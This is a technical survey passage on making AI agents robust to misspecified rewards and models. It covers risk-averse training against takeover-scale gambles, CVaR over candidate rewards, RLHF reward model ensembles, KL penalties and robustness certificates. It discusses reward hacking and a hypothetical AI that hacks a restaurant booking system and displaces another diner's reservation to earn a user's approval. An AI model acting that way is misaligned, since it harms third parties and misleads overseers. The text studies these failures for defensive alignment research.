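Trainers can afford to offer an AI only small gambles, but a chance to take over the world is a very large gamble. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to high stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes, in which the safe option was labelled "Cooperate".

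| Training method | Choice of "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers, with or without exact ties | about 70% |

The effect persisted across 98 orders of magnitude, and similar effects appeared in larger and smaller models and in two other model families. But even with the best methods, the model passed up the safe option about 30% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues conclude is too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

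A model might also learn the format of the questions instead of a general preference. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) addressed this by training on a description of a character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model that could see the description acted as teacher, and the student learned to behave the same way without seeing it. The training never included the benchmark's menus of numbered gambles.

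Later tests changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or having the model act through a software tool. For two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the benchmark's own format. For two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. When the test had no menu of options, benchmark-trained models often put their whole budget into the gamble.

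As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer quick rewards over larger, later ones, which is a problem for a scheme that relies on deferred bonuses. If an AI discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the payment after five years would have to be nearly $3,000 instead of $633. That is still cheap, but an AI that cared only about the next few days would ignore the bonus altogether. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious. It turned down every gamble that was only slightly better than declining under the target utility function.

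## Risk aversion over candidate reward functions

If an agent is certain of a wrong reward function, risk aversion cannot correct it, because every reweighting of the outcomes keeps the same scores. Several methods therefore treat the reward function itself as unknown. The agent holds a probability distribution ν over candidate reward functions, based on demonstrations, human ratings or the designers' own attempt at a reward. Under each candidate R, a policy π has an expected return J_R(π), averaged over chance outcomes. The agent maximises

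CVaR_α( J_R(π) ), with R drawn from ν,

which is CVaR over models, with reward functions in place of transition models.

Suppose an agent gives weight 0.8 to a reward function under which a shortcut earns 120, and weight 0.2 to one under which the shortcut earns nothing. Honest work earns 88 under both. The shortcut's mean reward is 96, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. An agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.2 averages over only the worst fifth of the weight, which for the shortcut is the second reward function. The shortcut's CVaR is 0 and honest work's is 88, so this agent does the honest work.

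| Weight on "worthless" | Shortcut's mean | Shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.2 | Risk-neutral choice | CVaR choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84 | 0 | Honest work | Honest work |
| 0.2 | 96 | 0 | Shortcut | Honest work |
| 0.1 | 108 | 60 | Shortcut | Honest work |
| 0.05 | 114 | 90 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 0 | 120 | 120 | Shortcut | Shortcut |

If the shortcut is in fact worthless, the risk-neutral agent must give that possibility a weight of about 0.27 to choose correctly, while the CVaR agent needs only about 0.053. If the agents give it no weight, both take the shortcut at every α. By the posterior-weight lemma, the CVaR is a lower bound on the intended return if the intended reward has a weight of at least α and the transition model is right.

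### The designer's reward as evidence

The candidates and their weights have to come from somewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed deriving them from the proxy reward. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. The proxy is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations and poor evidence about anything else. In symbols,

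P(R̂ | R) ∝ exp( β E[R(ξ)] ),

where ξ is the trajectory of an agent that pursues the proxy R̂ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the intended reward R.

In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for keeping off the grass, and never thinks of lava. The training map has no lava, so a heavy penalty on lava would have led to the same behaviour there as no penalty. The proxy reward therefore gives no evidence about whether the designer wants lava penalised, and the posterior stays as uncertain about lava as the prior was. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava.

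Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5% lava and counted the runs in which the robot touched any. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, their method reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell and had no lava detector. The method still worked well if the designer had fitted the proxy directly to those numbers, but it did worse if the proxy relied on a classifier trained on grass, dirt and targets. The classifier's labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour in training and to estimate its uncertainty.

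Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would go around an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it goes around lava.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced the worst case with CVaR and let the designer mix it with the mean:

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, with λ between 0 and 1.

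In one test, a factory has to decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while neglect is cheap on average but could be very expensive. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the risk-neutral policy never replaced anything. The CVaR policy at α = 0.01 (0.99 in the paper's notation) always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little expected return for a large gain in CVaR.

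These comparisons draw rewards from the agent's own distribution, so they measure how well the method hedges when that distribution is right. Brown and colleagues state that their algorithm "does not guarantee safety".

### The choice of zero

Adding a constant to a reward function does not change which option scores highest under it, but it can change the worst case across several reward functions. In the shortcut example, adding 200 to both scores under the second candidate gives the shortcut 200 and honest work 288. Honest work still scores 88 more under that candidate. But the worst fifth now comes from the first candidate, where the shortcut scores 120 and honest work 88, so the CVaR agent takes the shortcut.

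The usual remedy is to compare each policy with a baseline under the same candidate reward. With honest work as the baseline, the shortcut gains 32 under the first reward and loses 88 under the second, and adding a constant to either reward doesn't change these differences. The shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.2 is now −88 and honest work's is 0, so honest work is again the better choice.

The choice of baseline also affects behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines and got the best results with the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. In a grid world from Brown and colleagues, a demonstrator walked only on white cells, and the penalty for red cells was unknown. An agent that maximised the CVaR of its return took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too. An agent that maximised the CVaR of its advantage over the demonstrator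 avoided red cells.

### Planning with a set of rewards

Guarding against a wrong reward is computationally much easier than guarding against wrong transition probabilities. Grand-Clément traces the difference to the formula for expected return,

J_R(π) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a),

where μ(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes action a in state s. These frequencies do not depend on the reward, so the return is linear in R. A change in the transition probabilities alters the frequencies themselves, and the return is then no longer linear in what changed.

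For a finite list of rewards R₁, …, R_K, the best worst case is the solution of a linear program:

maximise t, subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) R_i(s, a) for every i,

where μ ranges over the frequencies that some policy can achieve. Planning against uncertain transitions usually requires *rectangularity*, the assumption that the opponent can choose the probabilities in each state separately. The reward problem doesn't need it. CVaR over sampled rewards is also a linear program, and Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. The obstacles to optimising CVaR over fixed but unknown transition models do not arise.

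The best policy under a risk-averse objective may be random. Suppose there are two actions, and one candidate reward function gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, while the other does the reverse. Always taking the same action has a worst case of 0. Tossing a coin at each step gives an expected reward of 0.5 per step under either candidate, or 5 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that could see its true reward would learn after one step which action to take, and its expected total would be 9.5. An agent with a misspecified reward usually can't do this, because it receives only the proxy reward.

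### Reward models trained on human ratings

Developers of language models rarely write a reward function by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score highly on it. As training goes on, the language model's answers become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model's errors matter more.

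One way to represent uncertainty about the reward is to train several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, starting from five pretrained language models that differed only in random seed. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

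They then combined the scores in groups of five. On a summarisation task, a judge model preferred the answers chosen by a single reward model to those of the original language model 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models had the same pretraining and to 90% when their pretraining differed.

Risk aversion contributed little to the gain. The minimum of five equally weighted scores is their CVaR at α = 0.2, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the alternatives. The plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum is also more cautious than the objective at the start of this section, because it uses the worst reward model for each answer separately instead of one worst model for the whole policy.

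Neither kind of ensemble stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all five members shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training, about half of the model's answers did. If all five reward models overrate lists by the same amount, the minimum of their scores is too high by that amount too. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the model's summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers.

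*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that fits this pattern. Suppose one training process produces reward models independently, and a language model is trained on the average of n of them. As n grows, the language model's true reward approaches that of a model trained on the process's average reward function, at a rate of 1/√n. The reward error disappears in the limit if that average function equals the intended reward, but if the process is biased, the ensemble converges to the biased reward.

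### Pessimism about the learned reward

Instead of a short list of reward models, the agent can consider every reward model that fits the ratings. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model to minimise

(score of its favourite answers − score of reference answers) + β × (error in predicting the ratings).

The first term lowers the scores of the favourite answers, which are those the reward model ranks highest among n samples. The second keeps the reward model consistent with the human ratings. Training can easily lower the score of an answer unlike anything in the data, because no rating supports a higher one. The method can therefore guard against exploits that nobody listed in advance.

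When a language model used this reward model to pick the best of several summaries, its pick beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. Further training against the pessimistic reward also worked without a penalty for moving away from the data. Xu and colleagues prove that the selected answers are about as good as those any other reward model would select, provided the data cover the other model's selections. The result assumes that the ratings reflect the true reward. If raters consistently prefer a flattering answer, the second term keeps that answer's score high.

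Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an adversary change the learned reward scores of the possible answers to each prompt by a total of at most δ. Standard robust training maximises the reward under the worst such change. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case *regret*, the shortfall in reward from the best policy under the same changed scores.

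Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a shortcut with a learned score of 120 and honest work with a learned score of 88. The intended reward gives the shortcut a score of 0. We set δ to 120, just large enough for the candidate reward functions to include the intended one.

| Objective | Probability of shortcut | Reward if the shortcut is worthless | Reward if the learned scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|
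| Learned score alone | 100% | 0 | 120 |
| Worst-case regret | 63% | 32 | 108 |
| Worst-case reward | 50% | 44 | 104 |

Both robust policies still take the shortcut at least half the time, even though the set contains the intended reward. The ball is symmetric, so the opponent could instead subtract 120 from the score for honest work. The CVaR agent with weight 0.2 on the second candidate does only honest work because its distribution identifies which score is in doubt.

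In language-model experiments, the regret method reached a peak of 1.43 on a held-out "gold" reward, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. Standard robust training, which is pessimistic about the reward, reached only 0.79, so it did worse than the two algorithms that don't account for errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues choose δ by calibration and let it grow as the language model moves away from its starting point.

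### A KL penalty as protection against a wrong reward

Most training from human feedback includes a penalty λKL(π, π₀) for departing from a reference model π₀. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this penalty as an effective but restrictive defence against reward exploitation. Several theoretical papers give it a worst-case interpretation. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proved that a bonus for random behaviour, which is closely related to a KL penalty, makes a policy robust to certain changes in the reward. *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) and *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to wider families of penalties.

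For the KL penalty the identity is

E_π[R̂] − λKL(π, π₀) = min { E_π[R′] : E_π₀[exp((R̂ − R′)/λ)] ≤ 1 }.

The penalised score is thus the policy's worst expected reward over a set of alternatives R′. This follows from the same duality as the worst-case form of the entropic risk measure. The worst alternative is R̂ − λ ln(π/π₀), which lowers the reward of whatever training has made more likely.

As with CVaR, the objective determines the set of candidate rewards. Here the set depends on λ and π₀, and in Eysenbach and Levine's version also on the policy being evaluated. Nobody has checked that the set contains the intended reward R, and often it can't. If the proxy R̂ overrates some answers that π₀ can give and underrates none, the average of exp((R̂ − R)/λ) exceeds 1 for every λ, so R is outside the set.

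An inequality that holds for any R has an extra term:

E_π[R] ≥ E_π[R̂] − λKL(π, π₀) − λ ln E_π₀[exp((R̂ − R)/λ)].

Wang and colleagues use a version of it to justify increasing δ as KL grows. They note that the last term is unknown and treat it as a constant.

Suppose the reference model takes the shortcut 1% of the time. The proxy scores the shortcut at 120 and honest work at 88, but the shortcut is worthless. The best policy under the penalised objective then behaves as follows.

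| λ | Probability of shortcut | Penalised score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 20% | 90.1 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 86% | 97.7 | 12.4 |
| 2 | more than 99.99% | 110.8 | 0.0 |

As the penalty weakens, the penalised score rises and the true reward collapses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the loss, which depends on the proxy's error through e^(error/λ). In the example, the error of 120 multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^(120/λ), so halving λ squares this factor.

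The penalty can fail more severely if large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed proxy errors, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. They proved that some policies then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with only a tiny KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than that model.

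For example, suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model. A policy that copies the reference model 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer with an error above one million, has an average error of at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02. The last term of the inequality is infinite, so the inequality gives no protection. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, no policy with a KL of 0.02 could have an average error above 0.2.

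Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. The open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may not. This result doesn't apply to the shortcut, because the shortcut's error is not independent of its true value.

Bounding the scores would rule out heavy tails if the true reward is also bounded. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume bounded rewards and prove that a small average error under the reference model then limits the loss. But the constant in their bound can be as large as e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute score, which is about 2.6 billion for M = 120 and λ = 10. In the table above, the true reward falls to zero even though every score is bounded.

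### When the model of the human is wrong

Each of these methods needs the intended reward, or something close to it, among its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this limitation in their own method. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a reward linear in those values could hardly express what the designer wants. A richer class of rewards would help, but the agent could still fail by misreading the evidence, even with the right reward among its candidates.

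To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how accurate this model has to be. Suppose the algorithm assumes that a person with reward R behaves according to f(R), while real people behave according to g(R). The algorithm then infers a reward R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to this mistake, up to ε, only if R₁ is always within a distance ε of R. Their distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The standard models, which treat people as optimal apart from some noise, are certainly wrong to some degree.

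In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a user who asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation, and the user sees a confirmed table and gives a thumbs up. Dragan also describes an experiment on tasks with a known reward, in which training on human feedback raised the evaluators' ratings while actual performance fell.

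A few such ratings can undo the protection in the shortcut example. Suppose the agent again starts with a weight of 0.2 on the intended reward, under which the shortcut is worthless, and assumes that raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. The raters can't see what is wrong with the shortcut and prefer it in eight of ten comparisons. Each vote for the shortcut multiplies the odds against the intended reward by four, and each vote for honest work divides them by four. The odds rise from 4:1 to about 16,000:1, and the shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.2 rises from 0 to almost 120. A lead of two votes would have been enough to change the agent's choice.

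Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask its designers. That would work well for lava, which a designer recognises as soon as somebody mentions it. It would not help with the restaurant booking if the only question is whether the user is happy with the table, because somebody would have to check the restaurant's records to find the problem.

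## What a robustness certificate has to contain

The restaurant's records would expose the dishonest booking because they come from outside the agent's own calculations. A robustness certificate also depends on outside evidence. It has four parts, in this order:

1. a named set of models and reward functions;
2. evidence that the true model and the intended reward are in the set;
3. a bound, taken over the whole set, on the cost of the policy that will actually run;
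4. a statement of what the bound omits.

A robustness certificate has to define the set of transition models and reward functions it covers, precisely enough to tell whether a given case belongs to the set. A promise that a robot can handle "reasonable variation in friction" fails this test, because nobody could tell whether a particular wet floor is included. A set of transition models with one fixed reward function is well defined, but a certificate for that set offers no protection against a wrong reward.

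The evidence is invalid if it comes from the nominal model itself or from conditions different from those the agent will meet.

The bound is invalid if it comes from a search that may have missed the worst model. Training against an adversary or a collection of simulators finds some bad models, but the set may contain worse ones. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* points out that the true worst case may lie between the sampled models. Calculating the worst case exactly may be impractical. Grand-Clément shows that, for general convex sets, it can be NP-hard to decide whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given level. The safe alternative is to enlarge the set until the calculation becomes easy, for example by letting the opponent choose the probabilities in each state separately. This gives a looser bound that is still valid.

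A bound also applies to only one policy. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) notes that changing the policy can change which model is worst. If engineers retrain the agent or add an emergency stop, they can keep the set and the evidence but must recompute the bound.

Stating what the certificate omits prevents misreading. For example, a bound of 15.5 on the bridge's mean cost does not rule out a cost of 100 on any particular day.

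### From a logbook to a risk level

Suppose the highway authority's log shows two blockages in 100 crossings, and the costs of 10 and 100 are right. The nominal blocking probability is then 0.02. For the named set, take every blocking probability up to a limit p̄, chosen so that a bridge with that probability would produce two or fewer blockages in only 5% of such logs:

(1 − p̄)¹⁰⁰ + 100 p̄ (1 − p̄)⁹⁹ + 4,950 p̄² (1 − p̄)⁹⁸ = 0.05.

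The solution, p̄ = 0.0616, is a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Whatever the true probability is, the procedure gives a limit below it for at most one log in twenty. The mean cost of the bridge is therefore at most 10 + 90 × 0.0616 = 15.5, with 95% confidence.

The limit is 3.08 times the nominal probability. CVaR at α = 1/3.08 = 0.325 has the same ambiguity set, so it gives the same bound, 10 + 1.8/0.325 = 15.5. A CVaR calculation can therefore give the third part of a certificate, provided that α comes from the log.

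| Record | 95% limit on blocking | Matching α | Bound on mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 6.2% | 0.32 | 15.5 | 28 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.69 | 12.6 | 28 |
| 20,000 in 1,000,000 | 2.02% | 0.99 | 11.8 | 28 |

As the evidence grows, the matching α rises towards 1 and the bound falls towards the nominal mean of 11.8. A designer who sets α at 0.1 out of caution gets a bound of 28 however much evidence there is. The match is exact only because the bridge has two outcomes, so one ratio describes the whole error.

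### A flood that nobody has recorded

Now suppose that the authority has also logged 100 tunnel crossings, all of them dry. If the tunnel floods with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0295. (Statisticians approximate this limit as 3/n and call it the rule of three.) If a flooded crossing costs 1,000, the tunnel's mean cost is at most

0.9705 × 20 + 0.0295 × 1,000 = 48.9.

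No density-ratio set around the original model can express this bound, because the model assigns zero probability to a flood. A planner that compares 48.9 with the bridge's 15.5 takes the bridge, whereas the CVaR agent at α = 0.1 took the tunnel. In the original example the tunnel flooded three times in ten, so the chance of 100 consecutive dry crossings would have been about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and an ordinary logbook would have exposed the error.

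The comparison uses two limits, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are right with at least 90% confidence. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, the joint confidence is at least 95%. The limits then rise to 7.0% for blockages and 3.6% for floods, and the bounds rise to 16.3 and 55.5. A joint statement deals with the optimizer's curse because it holds for whichever route the planner picks after seeing the figures.

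The log contains no surprises of any kind, so 2.95% is an upper bound on the total probability of everything that has not yet happened, including floods and events nobody has thought of. The log doesn't show how much those events would cost. If the worst of them could cost a million, their expected cost is at most about 29,500.

The bridge deserves the same treatment. Its log shows no collapse, but the bound of 15.5 assumes that the bridge can only be open or blocked. Suppose an unseen event on the bridge could also cost 1,000. The log limits blockages and surprises together to 6.16%, and surprises alone to 2.95%. In the worst case, the mean cost is

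0.9384 × 10 + 0.0321 × 100 + 0.0295 × 1,000 = 42.1.

The bridge's lead over the tunnel shrinks from 33 to 7. Most of the lead came from listing a disaster for only one of the two routes. The fourth part of a certificate should disclose choices like this.

### Sets that allow new outcomes

A *contamination set* contains every model of the form (1 − ε)P + εR, where R can be any distribution over a stated range of outcomes. In other words, the nominal model is right except in a fraction ε of cases, when anything in the range can happen. A *total variation set* contains every distribution over that range that differs from P by at most ε in the probability of any event. If M is the highest cost in the range, the worst-case means are

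contamination: (1 − ε) E_P[Z] + εM,

total variation: (1 − ε) CVaR_{1−ε}(Z) + εM.

Under contamination, every outcome loses the same proportion of its probability. Under total variation, the opponent removes probability ε from the lowest-cost outcomes, which leaves the worst fraction 1 − ε of the nominal distribution, so the second formula contains a CVaR. For the tunnel, which has a single modelled outcome, both formulas give 48.9 when ε = 0.0295 and M = 1,000. The term εM, which is absent from CVaR under the nominal model, requires an upper limit on costs. Without that limit, both bounds are infinite.

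In a task with several steps, the designer also needs to know what the agent can do after the surprise. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) gives an example with a good and a bad state. In the nominal model, an agent that starts in the good state never leaves it, so it collects no data about the bad state. The worst model in a total variation set sends the agent to the bad state, so no learning algorithm can reliably find the best robust policy.

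Researchers usually avoid this problem by making an assumption about failure. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025), for instance, assumes failure states that the agent can never leave and that give no reward. Without some such condition, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, according to *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025). The tunnel calculation makes a similar assumption by setting the cost of a flood at 1,000.

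The radius of a *Wasserstein set* limits the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends these sets for rare events, which may be missing from the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes of the radius. At zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution. Once the radius reaches the greatest distance between two possible outcomes, the set includes every distribution that puts all probability on a single outcome, so the planner again guards against the worst one.

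The designer also has to choose a distance that reflects what matters. Suppose that under the model the tunnel is always dry, and the outcome is the water level in metres, from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.03, the opponent can flood the tunnel to one metre 3% of the time, or leave three centimetres of water in it every day. If the cost rises evenly from 20 to 1,000 over the metre, the worst-case mean is 49.4 either way. But if engines stall at 0.3 metres and the cost jumps from 20 to 1,000 there, the opponent can use the same radius to stop 10% of crossings, and the worst-case mean is 118. The designer therefore has to know how cost depends on depth, as well as how often the tunnel floods.

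### Planning with a set estimated from data

Much of the theory of robust reinforcement learning takes the uncertainty set as given. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the designer prescribes the shape and size of an uncertainty set around a nominal model, and the agent uses samples from that model to find the policy with the best worst-case performance over the set. More samples locate the centre of the set more precisely, but they do not show that the true model is within the prescribed radius.

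In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) also derives the radius from the data. The next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as the day's demand in a warehouse. The planner has N independent observations of the disturbance and considers every distribution within a radius ε of the observed frequencies. The opponent may pick a different distribution from this set at each step. Ramani proves that if the set contains the true distribution, the chosen policy's true cost is at most the computed worst-case cost, for every starting state at once. For several ways of measuring distance, the radius can be chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. That radius shrinks as N grows, and the policy's cost approaches the lowest achievable.

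Planning with the observed frequencies alone has no such guarantee. Ramani constructs a small problem in which the planner's estimated cost is an upper bound on the true cost of its policy with probability exactly one half for every odd sample size and at most three quarters for every even one, so more data never raises the probability above three quarters.

The guarantee still rests on assumptions. For Wasserstein sets, the planner has to assume how heavy the true distribution's tails are, because the constants in the formula for the radius depend on this. For total variation, there is a formula for the radius when the disturbance can take finitely many values. For relative entropy, Ramani gives only an approximate formula, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that relative-entropy sets are typically not confidence sets for an unknown distribution.

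When the planner estimates transition probabilities from counts, Grand-Clément suggests basing the interval around each one on the number of observations behind it. All the intervals must hold at once, so they share the allowed error. With 1,000 state–action pairs and an overall error rate of 5%, each pair gets 0.005%, which raises the upper limit on the probability of an event never seen in n trials from about 3/n to 9.9/n.

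A Bayesian can instead use a *credible set*, which contains the true model with a stated posterior probability. If the set holds 95% of the posterior, then with that probability the policy's expected cost is at most its worst case over the set. Planning with such a set therefore gives a conservative bound for percentile optimisation, which Benyamine and colleagues describe as optimising a chosen quantile of the return over models.

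With a uniform prior, the 95% credible limits are 6.1% for blockages and 2.9% for floods, almost the same as before. If the designer's prior is instead equivalent to 9,900 imagined dry crossings, the credible limit on flooding drops to 0.03% and the tunnel's bound to 20.3, although the log still has only 100 entries. The certificate therefore needs to state how much of the evidence comes from the log and how much from the prior.

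### Risk aversion on top of robustness

If α is derived from data, it can no longer express the designer's dislike of bad outcomes. The planner can instead keep α for risk and add Ni and Lai's separate cap K for model error, which means computing the nominal CVaR at level α/K. With two blockages in 100 crossings, K is 3.08, so a designer who wants α = 0.1 computes CVaR at level 0.0325 and gets 65.4 for the bridge.

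Their formula can't handle the tunnel, where the nominal flood probability is zero, but the limit is easy to calculate directly. If the flood probability is at most 0.0295, the worst tenth of crossings has an average cost of at most (0.0295 × 1,000 + 0.0705 × 20)/0.1 = 309. The table assumes 2% of logged bridge crossings were blocked, no tunnel crossing flooded, and nothing else unexpected happens. Each limit has 95% confidence.

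| Crossings logged on each route | Worst mean, bridge | Worst mean, tunnel | Worst CVaR at 0.1, bridge | Worst CVaR at 0.1, tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.5 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 309 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 22.9 | 36.0 | 49.3 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 22.9 |

A risk-neutral planner takes the bridge in every row. The risk-averse planner takes the bridge until the tunnel has a long enough record, then switches to the tunnel. Its caution about outcomes stays constant while its caution about the model decreases, which isn't possible with a single α.

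Ni and Lai also allow the cap to vary with the state and action, so a planner could set a higher cap where records are scarce and a lower one where they are plentiful. They call the resulting measure NCVaR and compute it with a recursion like that of Chow and colleagues. The two recursions are identical when every cap is 1, so the NCVaR recursion can have the same flaw that Hau and colleagues found. A designer can still use the algorithm to propose a policy and then compute the bound for that policy separately.

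Their version for relative-entropy sets needs a correction, because it combines the two allowances into one EVaR level and the resulting figure can be too small. Suppose a loss of 1 has probability 0.5 in the nominal model and 0.6 in reality. At α = 0.6 the true CVaR is 1, but their formula gives about 0.97 even with exactly the right model-error budget.

### Records from the wrong conditions

All of these limits depend on the logged observations being independent and coming from the conditions the agent will face. If the 100 dry tunnel crossings took place on ten days, and a flood lasts all day, the log amounts to ten independent observations. The 95% upper limit on the probability of flooding then rises from 3% to 26%, and the bound on the tunnel's mean cost from 48.9 to 274.

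If all the crossings took place in summer, a formula based only on their number can't describe the winter. Ramani bounds how far a policy falls short of the best one when it is planned with samples from one distribution and used under another. The bound has two terms. The first reflects sampling error, and the planner can make it as small as desired with more data. The second is proportional to the distance between the two distributions and doesn't depend on the number of samples.

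An engineer can estimate the second term from other evidence. If winter adds at most five percentage points to the chance of a blockage, the limit for the bridge becomes 11.2% and the bound becomes 20.0. The five-point figure has to come from winter records or knowledge of the road.

A cautious designer can always widen the set, but the bound may then become too loose to use. High-dimensional disturbances cause the same problem even if the designer doesn't widen the set. In Ramani's Wasserstein formula, for a disturbance with m components, where m is at least three, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m) once the number of samples N is large enough. Halving the radius takes eight times as much data with three components and 1,024 times as much with ten. Problem-specific knowledge, such as which components affect the cost, can reduce the number of components the set has to cover.

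### Rewards without a ground truth

Blockages leave a record that anyone can count. A certificate for the reward needs similar records of what the designers wanted, but the methods above don't supply them. Ramani assumes the cost function is known, and Benyamine and colleagues assume the rewards are known.

An audit can sometimes fill the gap. Suppose every piece of work a policy produces scores 80, but its true value is either 80 or zero. Auditors examine 100 randomly chosen pieces and find none worthless. If they would recognise every worthless piece, we can be 95% confident that at most 2.95% of the policy's work is worthless, and therefore that its average true value is at least 77.6.

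If the auditors recognise each worthless piece only with probability d, the same record limits the share of worthless work to 0.0295/d. At d = 0.5 this is 5.9%, and the guaranteed value is 75.3. When d is below 0.0295, the limit exceeds 100%, so a clean audit guarantees nothing. Estimating d requires test cases with known answers, which may not exist for work that nobody can yet judge, such as a plan for aligning a more powerful AI. The sample must also come from the final policy, since further training could teach the policy to produce the kinds of bad work that auditors miss.

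A set of candidate rewards is still useful when no audit is possible, because the planner can hedge against every reward in the set. But without evidence that the intended reward is in the set, the resulting bound is conditional on its being there.

### When no listed model is exactly true

A Bayesian planner does badly if its list of models omits the true one, and any list of exact models of the real world is bound to be incomplete. *Infra-Bayesianism* is an attempt to reason without an exact model. Its hypotheses can be sets of distributions, so they can leave part of the world unspecified.

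*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops this idea for an agent that learns while it acts. Each hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every action. In each round, the environment can choose any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything that happened before. For example, a hypothesis might be that the tunnel floods with probability at most 3% on any day, whatever the season or recent rainfall. This can be true even if nobody can model how rain causes the floods. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot, which could describe objects with ordinary probabilities and people with sets of distributions.

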